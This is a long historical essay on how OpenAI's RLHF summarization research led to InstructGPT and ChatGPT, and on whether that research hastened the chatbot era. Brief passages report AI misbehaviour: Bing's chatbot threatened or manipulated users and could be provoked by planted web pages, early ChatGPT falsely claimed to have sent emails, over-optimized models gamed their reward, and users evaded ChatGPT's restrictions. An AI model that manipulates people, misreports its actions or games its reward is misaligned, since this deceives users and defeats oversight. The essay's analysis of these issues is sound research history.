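In a December 2021 interview, Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who hosts the podcast AXRP, introduced Christiano as someone who had eventually run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Christiano said that Leike "took over for me at OpenAI", and that he himself had spent most of his time writing code until a year earlier. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so neither man could have been shaping his remarks for an argument about it. The remarks confirm who led the team and roughly when, but they don't show how ready the method was.

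### The people who carried over

The author lists give a check on Christiano's memory. Each paper after 2019 also has a footnote that names the team and its leaders:

| Paper | Published | Team and leaders listed | Authors | Also authors of the Reddit paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | None | 8 | 6 |
| Stiennon and colleagues (Reddit) | September 2020 | Reflection team: Christiano | 9 | – |
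| Wu and colleagues (books) | September 2021 | Alignment team: Leike and Christiano | 7 | 6 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | January 2022 | Alignment team: Lowe and Leike | 20 | 4 |

Jeff Wu and Christiano co-wrote all four papers. Only they, Lowe and Long Ouyang co-wrote both the Reddit paper and the InstructGPT paper, but the continuity was greater than that number suggests because the four held the central roles. Wu and Ouyang contributed equally to the book project and are the first two names on the InstructGPT paper. Lowe worked full-time on both summarization projects for most of their duration before he led InstructGPT. The people who turned RLHF into a product had therefore learned to use it on summaries.

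The footnotes are less clear about Lowe's separate team. Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT a joint project of the Alignment team, also named in the book paper, and list two team leads. That could describe two groups working together or one group that had not yet formally split. Christiano left OpenAI before the InstructGPT paper came out, so he may have known about the later stages of the reorganization only secondhand.

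Several of the summarization researchers also helped build OpenAI's language models. Five of the 2019 paper's eight authors (Tom Brown, Daniel Ziegler, Wu, Alec Radford and Amodei) also co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, with Brown as first author. This overlap makes it harder to credit later products to "safety research" or "capabilities research".

Some labelers also worked on more than one of the projects. Stiennon and colleagues thanked 36 contractors by name, fewer than half of the roughly 80 they had hired. The book paper names 42, including 18 from the Reddit list. Ouyang and colleagues named 39, 12 of whom are on at least one earlier list. The lists may leave out others who returned. Returning contractors already knew how to compare outputs by the researchers' standards, but OpenAI chose the InstructGPT labelers with a new screening test, so experience with summaries was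 not enough to be hired.

### The method and where its parts came from

Ouyang and colleagues state that their method for InstructGPT follows the 2019 and 2020 papers. They also borrowed smaller decisions from the 2020 work. Both teams used human-written text to set the zero point of the reward model's scores, taking it from reference summaries in 2020 and from labelers' example answers for InstructGPT. Both also started the value function as a copy of the reward model and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room.

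The papers contain less evidence about code. Ziegler is not an author of the InstructGPT paper, but its acknowledgements list him among the people who contributed to the infrastructure used to train and deploy the models. He had worked on all three earlier language projects, so some of their software was probably reused for InstructGPT. This is an inference, because the acknowledgements don't identify which software he contributed.

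Several essential parts of the method came from outside Irving's and Christiano's team. John Schulman, who later led the work on ChatGPT, was the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. Ziegler and colleagues credit the KL penalty to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had trained models with rewards based on music theory before applying similar methods to dialogue. The technique for turning comparisons into scores came from research on ranking, and others had used it to order search results by what people clicked on. The summarization team's contribution was to get these parts working together on large language models, with human judgments reliable enough to be worth optimizing for.

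### What the book project contributed

According to Christiano, the book project was a second branch that began alongside the production work. The dates support his account, since customers were already using the first InstructGPT models when the book paper came out. Building those models did not require the book results. But the two branches overlapped for most of 2021 and shared several people, so the book project could have influenced the later InstructGPT models, which were trained with RLHF.

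The clearest technical connection is minor. Ouyang and colleagues cite the book paper when they discuss how long to continue supervised fine-tuning. Their model began to overfit after one pass through the labelers' examples, much as Wu and colleagues had found. The InstructGPT team trained for 16 passes anyway, because the reward model's scores and people's ratings continued to improve.

The labelers are a stronger link. Eleven of the 12 returning contractors on the InstructGPT list had worked on the book project, and six of those are not on the Reddit list. Some labelers may have learned the work by comparing passages from novels and then moved to customers' requests. The lists have no dates, though, so they may also have worked on both projects at once or on customers' requests first.

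To save reading time, InstructGPT's labelers ranked several outputs for each prompt. Ziegler and colleagues had already shown labelers four outputs at a time for the same reason in 2019, so the practice may not have come from the book project, despite the resemblance.

InstructGPT's training did not use task decomposition, the idea that distinguished the book project. Labelers did not split up difficult requests or get help from a model in judging the answers. Wu and colleagues had warned that their models made too many mistakes to deploy where summaries had to be accurate. The book project thus seems to have given ChatGPT some experienced people and a little practical knowledge, but not the project's method of oversight. Any credit or blame the summarization research deserves for ChatGPT belongs mainly to the Reddit experiment.

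### WebGPT and the move to conversation

ChatGPT also has a predecessor outside Lowe's production effort. In December 2021, Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and colleagues, including Schulman, published *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser and quoting the pages it used. As in the other projects, people supplied examples and then compared outputs. The team's best model combined imitation learning with best-of-N, the method that Stiennon and colleagues had compared with PPO, and did not use reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

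WebGPT is arguably oversight research too. A labeler may not know whether an answer about medicine or history is correct, but can check whether the quoted passages support it. The quotations help the labeler judge the answer, as Christiano and his colleagues wanted AI assistance to do. However, the source page may be wrong, or the quotation may be misleading.

The *WebGPT* acknowledgements show how close the paper's team was to the alignment team. Nakano and his co-authors thank Beth Barnes and Christiano for "suggesting the project", and Amodei for suggesting that they work on factual inaccuracy. Leike and Lowe took part in discussions, and Ziegler also commented on drafts. Christiano does not mention WebGPT in his history of his involvement in RLHF, so the acknowledgements add a second path by which his ideas may have reached ChatGPT.

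Five of WebGPT's 18 authors (Wu, Ouyang, Hilton, Schulman and Xu Jiang) also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. WebGPT's labelers were apparently new. The data-labeling company Surge AI helped the team collect its data, and none of the ten contractors thanked by name are on the lists in the Reddit, book or InstructGPT papers. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues suggested combining their method with WebGPT's to make models more truthful.

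In a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman recalled that answering questions had led naturally to conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and a model sometimes needs to ask what they mean. So after WebGPT, his group began building a chat assistant on top of GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. The assistant could browse the web at first, but the group came to put less emphasis on browsing because the model already knew so much. Schulman also recalled that OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still training models to follow instructions, because customers were using those models.

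On this account, ChatGPT grew out of a project that ran alongside InstructGPT, and the idea of a conversational assistant came from question answering rather than summarization. This is consistent with Christiano's history, which ends with the production team and his own departure. But a history that goes straight from Reddit summaries to InstructGPT to ChatGPT leaves out the group that built the chatbot.

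### What OpenAI disclosed at the launch

In its launch announcement, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and said it had trained the model by RLHF with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. People first wrote example conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model for the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT dataset, converted into dialogue, and fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on the combined data.

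To get comparisons for the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives for trainers to rank. It then ran the PPO stage as before, and repeated the process several times. The method differed modestly from InstructGPT's. The model now learned from conversations with several turns, and trainers had model-written suggestions to help them write the examples. The suggestions saved trainers some effort but did not help them check answers they lacked the knowledge to judge.

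OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same general method as InstructGPT and reused examples that labelers had produced for the earlier model. Twelve of the labelers named in the InstructGPT paper had also worked on summaries. Some of their answers to customers' requests may therefore have been part of ChatGPT's training, although OpenAI did not publish who wrote which examples.

The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI used RLHF, but unlike the InstructGPT paper, it does not measure how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI did not give the size of the new dataset or say how much the reward model and PPO improved the chatbot over supervised fine-tuning alone. It also published no technical paper on ChatGPT with a comparison like the one Ouyang and colleagues had made.

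### How far to trust the participants

All of these witnesses had reputations at stake. Christiano wrote his history two months after the launch, while defending himself against people who thought his research had sped up dangerous technology. It helped his defense to stress that RLHF was a first step toward more ambitious work on oversight. His admission that his own team had made the method look ready for production is more credible, because it was close to what his critics alleged. He did not have the same firsthand knowledge of ChatGPT's development, since he had left OpenAI nearly two years before its release.

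OpenAI had an interest in tracing its most popular product to alignment research, because it could then present safety and commercial success as the same project. Schulman was recalling his own achievement a year and a half later, when it was already famous, and such recollections tend to make the path look more deliberate than it was.

The papers of 2019 to 2022 show the same researchers applying the same procedure first to summaries and then to customers' requests. Because these papers predate the quarrel over ChatGPT, the main line of the history does not depend on participants' memories. The researchers had ordinary reasons to cite one another generously, but shared authorship and matching equations seem unlikely to mislead anyone about this connection. The evidence that the summarization research is an ancestor of ChatGPT is therefore very strong. The evidence is weaker on when the production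 team became independent and how much Schulman's group took from WebGPT rather than InstructGPT.

None of this establishes that ChatGPT needed the summarization research. Other work might also have led to it, and the papers themselves describe other researchers pursuing similar ideas. Ziegler and colleagues cite a concurrent project in which Florian Böhm and others fitted a reward function to people's ratings of news summaries and used it to train a summarizer by reinforcement learning. According to Stiennon and colleagues, that project used 2,500 rated summaries, and people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a system optimized for ROUGE. Other groups were already using human feedback on dialogue in 2019. In one project, researchers trained a chatbot on people's corrections of what it had said. In another, researchers learned rewards from people's judgments and used them to fine-tune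 dialogue models.

These projects were smaller than OpenAI's and did not lead to a general assistant, but they show that more than one team had the idea of training language systems on human judgments. OpenAI's researchers also made their work easier to copy. In 2019 they released code for reward modeling and fine-tuning, along with some of their labels, though the public code worked only with a 124-million-parameter model. In 2020 they released their full set of comparisons of Reddit summaries, which gave competitors a dataset for practicing the published method.

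## How much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success: comparing released systems

No published test compares ChatGPT with and without RLHF, so the nearest substitute is to compare products that companies trained in different ways. These comparisons are natural experiments in which nobody held other factors constant, so each is only as reliable as the account of what else differed.

### Two versions of GPT-3.5

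On November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003 to developers through its API. Both text-davinci-003 and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, came from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had pretrained on a mixture of text and code. Yutong's reply on Microsoft's support site, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, quotes OpenAI's model index, which lists text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002.

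According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the index also lists how OpenAI trained the models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME ("Feedback Made Easy"), which is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for quality. It trained text-davinci-003 using a reward model and PPO.

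Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 therefore tests reinforcement learning against imitation. It doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because FeedME, the method used to train text-davinci-002, also relies on labelers to choose which outputs the model will imitate. OpenAI said it took those outputs from all of its models. If that included models trained with PPO, text-davinci-002 was partly imitating the products of RLHF. OpenAI also warned that it generally used the best data available at the time, so text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as a different algorithm.

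The index also lists text-davinci-001, an earlier InstructGPT model, under FeedME. FeedME is probably the "slightly different training method" that OpenAI mentioned in a footnote when it made InstructGPT the default in January 2022. If so, OpenAI's customers used models trained by imitation for most of that year, and text-davinci-003 was the first product to use the full method from the InstructGPT paper.

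Ye and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, tested both models on nine language-understanding tasks. The newer model did about as well as the older one on most of them, but worse at classifying the sentiment of a text and at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. When asked what laptop reviewers thought of particular features, text-davinci-002 got 86.4% right and text-davinci-003 got 83.8%. With three solved examples in the prompt, the scores were 85.4% and 85.9%. The researchers concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like without adding much understanding. They ran the older model on at most 1,000 items from each dataset and the newer one on all of them, so small gaps mean little. The tasks also had short, fixed answers, unlike most of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

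Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* was more favorable to the new model, though Scale had an interest in the result because it had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback. Scale had both models label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, the older model, text-davinci-002, scored 91.6% and the new one 87.2%. Without examples, the new model scored more than 30% higher than the old one and roughly matched the old one's score with examples. The new model was also much better at writing rhyming poems.

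The two sets of results can be reconciled. Ye and colleagues tried many prompts and kept the three that worked best on each dataset, which would hide a weakness that appears only with ordinary requests. The newer model seems to have had no more knowledge than the older one but to have needed less careful prompting. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Jan Leike of OpenAI made a similar point at the time, saying the new model got higher preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the model it was built on.

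Length may explain some of those higher ratings, as it did with the Reddit summaries. Scale had both models summarize the introductions of 60 Wikipedia articles, and text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more. When asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model.

Christiano, arguing with critics in early 2023, called the difference between the two models real but modest. The gap looks larger in the InstructGPT paper, where labelers preferred the full method to supervised fine-tuning 73.4% of the time, but the supervised model there was trained to imitate only what labelers wrote. FeedME added outputs that people had picked as excellent, which makes it a stronger kind of imitation and a fairer comparison for RLHF.

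### ChatGPT and the models developers already had

ChatGPT spread far faster than anything OpenAI had sold through its API. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, two months after its release, and called this the fastest growth they could recall for a consumer internet application. They used data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, which showed an average of about 13 million visitors a day that month, more than twice December's figure. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. By then the company had replaced the underlying model several times and added search, images and many other features, so the later growth is weak evidence about how it trained the first version.

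Text-davinci-003 is a useful comparison because it shared ChatGPT's general method and family of base models. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model OpenAI later offered developers, performed about as well as text-davinci-003 on most of their tasks and worse on three. Greater ability therefore doesn't explain why ChatGPT became famous and text-davinci-003 did not.

The most obvious difference between ChatGPT and the older models was access. OpenAI made ChatGPT free during what it called a research preview, and anyone could use it by typing into a web page. Its training on conversations also let it answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, dispute false premises and refuse some requests. The public could try the older models in OpenAI's Playground, but those models were built for developers and had not been trained on conversations.

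A chat window alone had not been enough to make a chatbot popular. Microsoft had been testing one, code-named Sydney, for years, starting in India in late 2020 according to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, wrote that it had run in several markets for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, and that the first version used an older Microsoft language model called Turing-Megatron. Few people elsewhere noticed, but the tests were small and Microsoft didn't advertise them, so this is only weak evidence that the base model mattered a great deal.

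Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. One critic replied that earlier chatbots had failed because they said offensive or controversial things, and that fixing this with written examples would have taken much more work than with RLHF. Another participant had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, but found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. That impression is probably accurate, but it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of training on conversations, because ChatGPT had both and text-davinci-002 had neither.

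Dividing ChatGPT's success into shares for each ingredient may be a mistake. A free chat page would not have made up for an untuned GPT-3.5 that answered questions with more questions, and a well-trained assistant would not have reached the public if only developers could use it. If the product needed several things at once, removing any one of them could have lost most of the audience. The importance of RLHF then depends on whether OpenAI had a good enough replacement for it, and people on both sides of that question looked for evidence in a chatbot that Microsoft released ten weeks after ChatGPT.

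### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. It was usually polite but could turn hostile when users argued with it, and some users published conversations in which it threatened or tried to manipulate them.

In the online discussion *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Bing Chat misbehaved because it was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had fine-tuned in a hurry on sample dialogues, without RLHF. The developer Simon Willison, who passed the idea on to his readers, called it speculation. Branwen thought OpenAI might not have wanted to share its years of user feedback with Microsoft.

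The evidence that Microsoft had skipped RLHF was indirect. Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft, had described the chatbot's training in a presentation, and Branwen noticed that she seemed to describe supervised learning and nothing like ChatGPT's method. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the system needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Branwen took this as further proof, but OpenAI could equally have meant more supervised training.

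He later added a note saying that his guess had been confirmed. The GPT-4 part is better supported. Parakhin wrote that the chatbot ran on OpenAI's best model to date, and *Sydney (Microsoft)* also identifies it as an early GPT-4. The RLHF part is harder to establish, since a product presentation can leave out a training step for many reasons. An article in Communications of the ACM suggested instead that Microsoft had tried to attach an existing RLHF model to a newer base model and it hadn't worked.

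If Branwen was right, Bing showed how a strong model behaved without RLHF. One of Christiano's critics drew that conclusion, calling the chatbot economically unviable and saying it was what the next best method produced. The reply was that Microsoft had trained it badly. Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 did not do, and neither did LaMDA, a Google chatbot trained without RLHF. Repetition is a sign of poor supervised training, so Bing's failures might show only the effects of doing that training carelessly. The critic offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with supervised training alone, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

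Unlike ChatGPT at its launch, Bing also searched the web and read the results, so people could publish pages meant to provoke it and then have it find them. Because Bing had a different base model, a rushed schedule and live search, it is poor evidence about the effect of RLHF. It is better evidence that a company could release a chatbot built on one of the world's strongest models and still alarm its users.

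### Controlled tests of the substitutes

Researchers outside OpenAI later tested the alternatives more directly. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 items from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it a style of answering.

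Zhou and colleagues then had people compare LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of commercial systems. People judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although none of its examples was a dialogue, and it improved greatly when the researchers added 30 handwritten dialogues. This supports Christiano's idea that good dialogues might have been enough.

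However, LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different pretrained models, so the 65% doesn't isolate the effect of training method, and it includes ties. The researchers also wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves. Separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, but the researchers admitted that the groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions. A cleaner comparison was with a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples from a dataset called Alpaca. People tended to prefer LIMA to that model. This is good evidence that the quality of examples matters more than their number, which is the lesson the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses LIMA to teach, but it doesn't test whether training on examples works better than training on human comparisons of responses.

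Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran such a test on the Reddit summaries from 2020. Their method, DPO, keeps the human comparisons but does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The policy that does best under the 2020 reward formula, with its KL penalty of strength β, has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π^SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

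In words, the best policy takes the supervised model's probability for each summary y of post x and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the summary's score. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π^SFT(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible summary. But it is the same for any two summaries of one post, and the reward model's training formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the reward scores had been:

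loss(π_θ) = −E [ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π^SFT(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π^SFT(y_l|x)] ) ],

where y_w is the summary the labeler preferred and y_l the one the labeler rejected. Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy has become twice as likely as the supervised model to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser. The difference in brackets is 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.69, and σ(0.69) is about 0.67, so the policy implicitly gives the labeler's choice a 67% probability. Training pushes that number up, by making winners more likely and losers less likely.

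Rafailov and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter models on the comparisons that OpenAI had released. People preferred the DPO model's summaries to the PPO model's 58% of the time. They preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of the supervised model, which was trained only by imitation, 57% of the time. The second comparison had only 122 responses, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. The researchers also used a public implementation of PPO that may not have matched OpenAI's.

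They also tried fine-tuning the supervised model only on the summaries that labelers had preferred, which brought no significant improvement. This resembles FeedME, though with a much lower bar than a rating of 7 out of 7. DPO learned from both the preferred summaries and the rejected ones. The experiment therefore supports half of what nostalgebraist had suspected in 2020, because reinforcement learning was unnecessary on this task but the comparisons were needed.

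In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 experiment from scratch and published all their code. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each. As in OpenAI's results, larger models did better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries better than the human-written reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the roughly 70% for OpenAI's larger policy, which came from human labelers.

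The title refers to more than 20 small decisions that affect whether the method works. For example, the software fills short texts up to a standard length with a padding symbol. If the same symbol marks the end of a summary, training ignores both, and the model never learns to stop writing. Over-optimization also reappeared in two runs of the smallest model, which drifted much further from the supervised model than OpenAI's policies had, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs earned more reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Some of those summaries ran all the words together without spaces.

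These difficulties help explain why many developers of open models chose DPO, a simpler method. Huang and colleagues list Zephyr, Tulu and Mixtral as models trained with it. They also found that DPO predicted labelers' choices less accurately than a separate reward model did at all three model sizes.

Reinforcement learning has since returned to the center of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, but with rewards from programs that check whether a math answer is correct or code passes its tests. These rewards need no human labelers and are harder for a model to exploit than a reward model. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly on checkable rewards, then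 added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to them in a further stage. Developers still use preferences to train what no program can grade, such as tone, advice and refusals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the training of their own models only in outline, so outsiders can't tell how much the leading systems of 2026 still depend on human preferences.

### Average answers and rare failures

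For ordinary questions, OpenAI probably could have come close to matching ChatGPT by imitation alone. Its customers were already paying for models trained with FeedME, text-davinci-002 was competitive on standard tests, and LIMA's answers were often as good as those of text-davinci-003. People still tended to prefer models trained with RLHF, but a first-time user of a free chatbot might not have noticed the difference.

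A product open to the public also has to avoid terrible answers, and tests of average quality barely measure that. One participant in the argument over Bing pointed out that accuracy on a fixed set of tame questions is a poor guide to how a system will behave when thousands of people are trying to embarrass its owner. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples, for example, dealt with toxic or malicious requests. When Zhou and colleagues gave it 30 sensitive prompts, it responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implied. They acknowledged that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer.

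One reason to expect comparisons to help here is that they give a model information about which of its own answers are bad, since one of the two outputs is something the model wrote and a person rejected. Training on an example makes that answer more likely but doesn't provide this information. Developers can quickly collect many rejections for whatever the model is currently getting wrong. With imitation alone, they have to write good answers to enough similar requests and hope that the bad ones become rare.

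The evidence from released systems points the same way but is thin. Internet trolls did much less damage with ChatGPT than with Bing's chatbot, but Bing's other disadvantages could help explain the difference. Users also soon found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions, so RLHF reduced the failures without eliminating them. To settle the matter, someone would have to train one strong model by careful imitation and another by RLHF, with the same labeler time, and then let many hostile users attack both, but nobody has published such a test. Without it, the most likely answer is that imitation could have produced a chatbot almost as useful as ChatGPT in the first months, but OpenAI would have found it harder to leave open to everyone.

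## Did the research bring the commercial chatbot era forward?

If OpenAI could have built something close to ChatGPT by imitation alone, the summarization research may have changed little about when chatbots took off. People disagree about how much the research affected when chatbots became a mass-market business and when AI systems become powerful enough to be dangerous. Most people who have argued about this care more about the second date, and worry about the first because early commercial success could bring the second closer.

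The fullest public argument took place in early 2023 on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this claim so soon after ChatGPT's release.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka thought ChatGPT had sparked an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he guessed that this had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, because he considered it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

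Habryka also denied that somebody else was about to develop the method anyway. He counted a year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, probably without major updates to GPT-3. In that time no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He thought the extra money would bring in more competitors and shorten timelines, the time until AI systems can match or surpass people at most kinds of work. He considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the leaders of the existing AI laboratories, and thought regulation would be harder to pass if both were committed to a race.

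The gap between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT was actually about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to the end of November 2022. By itself, this correction supports Habryka's argument, since other companies had an extra year to copy the method and didn't. But OpenAI released instruction-following versions of GPT-3 during that period and then trained GPT-3.5, and ChatGPT appeared less than a year after that training finished.

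### Surprise, convenience and imitation

Christiano thought other differences mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it very easy to try. People had also not noticed how good GPT-3 was or how much language models had improved since, so ChatGPT surprised them and went viral. He argued that people were bound to notice eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He accepted that someone could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT a very destructive decision, but that would be a complaint about the release rather than the training method.

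OpenAI's dates put a rough limit on how much ChatGPT's release could have brought the commercial chatbot era forward. In his interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought that excitement forward by about 15 weeks at most. However, GPT-4 might have attracted less attention without a free chatbot that millions of people already used, and OpenAI might have released it later.

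This limit applies to the decision to release ChatGPT and less to RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF for GPT-4. Schulman recalled that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, which used everything the instruction-following team had built, were sometimes amazing but also made things up and produced some "pretty unhinged outputs". Without RLHF, OpenAI would have needed another way to make GPT-4 presentable too.

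Christiano answered that imitation works nearly as well. Patel asked Schulman a version of this question, whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to the public. Schulman said that developers with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but not with a single round of training on answers written by people. It is hard to train a model to match human writing exactly, even when the writing is excellent. Developers would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs and the model trained on the edited versions. Schulman said this looks a bit more like reinforcement learning, and called it "non-trivial".

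He also gave an example that favors imitation. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber for the user. As he remembered it, his team fixed this with only about 30 examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things. The model then applied the lesson to other abilities it lacked.

Schulman's testimony is the best available because he led the team and was not taking part in the dispute. It supports Christiano's view that a substitute for RLHF existed, but that substitute was more laborious than "imitation" suggests, and it relied on people's judgments of the model's own outputs, which is much of what RLHF contributes. A rival with only GPT-3.5 and a set of good dialogues would probably have released something worse, as Microsoft may have done with Bing's chatbot. OpenAI had the staff to make the substitute work well, so losing RLHF might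 have meant some months of extra work, but probably not years.

### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano said he had never doubted that people would use RLHF sooner or later. If a company didn't adopt it, he thought, that would most likely be because a cruder method worked just as well. For ChatGPT, he pointed to Schulman, who specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3. He thought Schulman would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good without any earlier work on RLHF.

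Schulman's account supports part of this. He told Patel that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him, and that his team did not get together to see what it could do with language models until after GPT-3.

Habryka was unimpressed by the example. He believed that Schulman also cared about safety and would have avoided RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. When Schulman explained on a podcast how his team changed direction, he talked about curiosity and what the models could do. That fits Christiano's reading better, although a podcast answer about ChatGPT's origins might leave out other motives.

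A bigger problem for Christiano is that Schulman's team was not working independently. Christiano had helped suggest its WebGPT project, and the team later mixed the instruction-following group's data with its own. Without the summarization research, Schulman's team would have started in late 2020 with no working method for training language models with human feedback. Irving started his larger team in 2018, and OpenAI published the Reddit results in September 2020, so the first working method took about two years, including time spent building software. Schulman's team had slightly more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so it could plausibly have finished on time, but with little time to spare.

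Habryka said he would find it more persuasive if RLHF teams had formed in organizations that Christiano had not influenced. Few such teams are known from before ChatGPT. Anthropic published a paper on training an assistant with RLHF in April 2022, but its founders included Amodei and other former OpenAI staff. Habryka overlooked DeepMind, another major laboratory with an RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. It used human preferences and reinforcement learning to train a question-answering model, described in March 2022, and a chatbot called Sparrow, announced that September. But Irving, who had started OpenAI's language work, was an author of both DeepMind papers, and DeepMind had also taken part in the 2017 experiment. Habryka was therefore still right that the method had spread mainly through people who had worked on it together.

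Google was working on chatbots without RLHF. Schulman remembered two of them, Meena and LaMDA, as good at chatting but designed more for fun, such as taking on a persona, than for practical jobs like fixing code. Google therefore had the idea of a chatbot and models to build one, but had not made a general assistant for the public.

Adoption was much faster after ChatGPT. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, Meta released Llama 2, with chat versions trained by RLHF. This suggests that a well-funded company could set up the method quickly once it saw a reason to. It doesn't show that Meta would have invented the method in that time, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published detailed descriptions of what worked.

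Several groups had the idea of training language models on human judgments by 2019, so it would certainly have survived without OpenAI's team. Far fewer people had the practical knowledge, such as how to get labelers and researchers to agree, how strong to make the KL penalty and when to stop optimizing. Without the summarization team, other researchers would probably have worked these things out a year or so later, with better models to practice on.

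### Why the market had not already done it

Habryka said he had been having this argument for about two years. He recalled that Christiano had doubted RLHF could matter much commercially, because otherwise more researchers interested in capabilities would have been working on it, but he admitted he might be misremembering. He also recalled that other defenders of the research used to say it probably wouldn't happen without them, whereas the defense now was that it would have happened anyway.

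Three weeks after Christiano's essay, the AI safety company Conjecture criticized the same reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), arguing that markets become efficient only when many informed people compete hard to find opportunities. Few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure, so a method could look obvious to one group and remain unused elsewhere. The slow spread of RLHF between 2020 and 2022 supports this, since any company that wanted a better product could have copied the published method.

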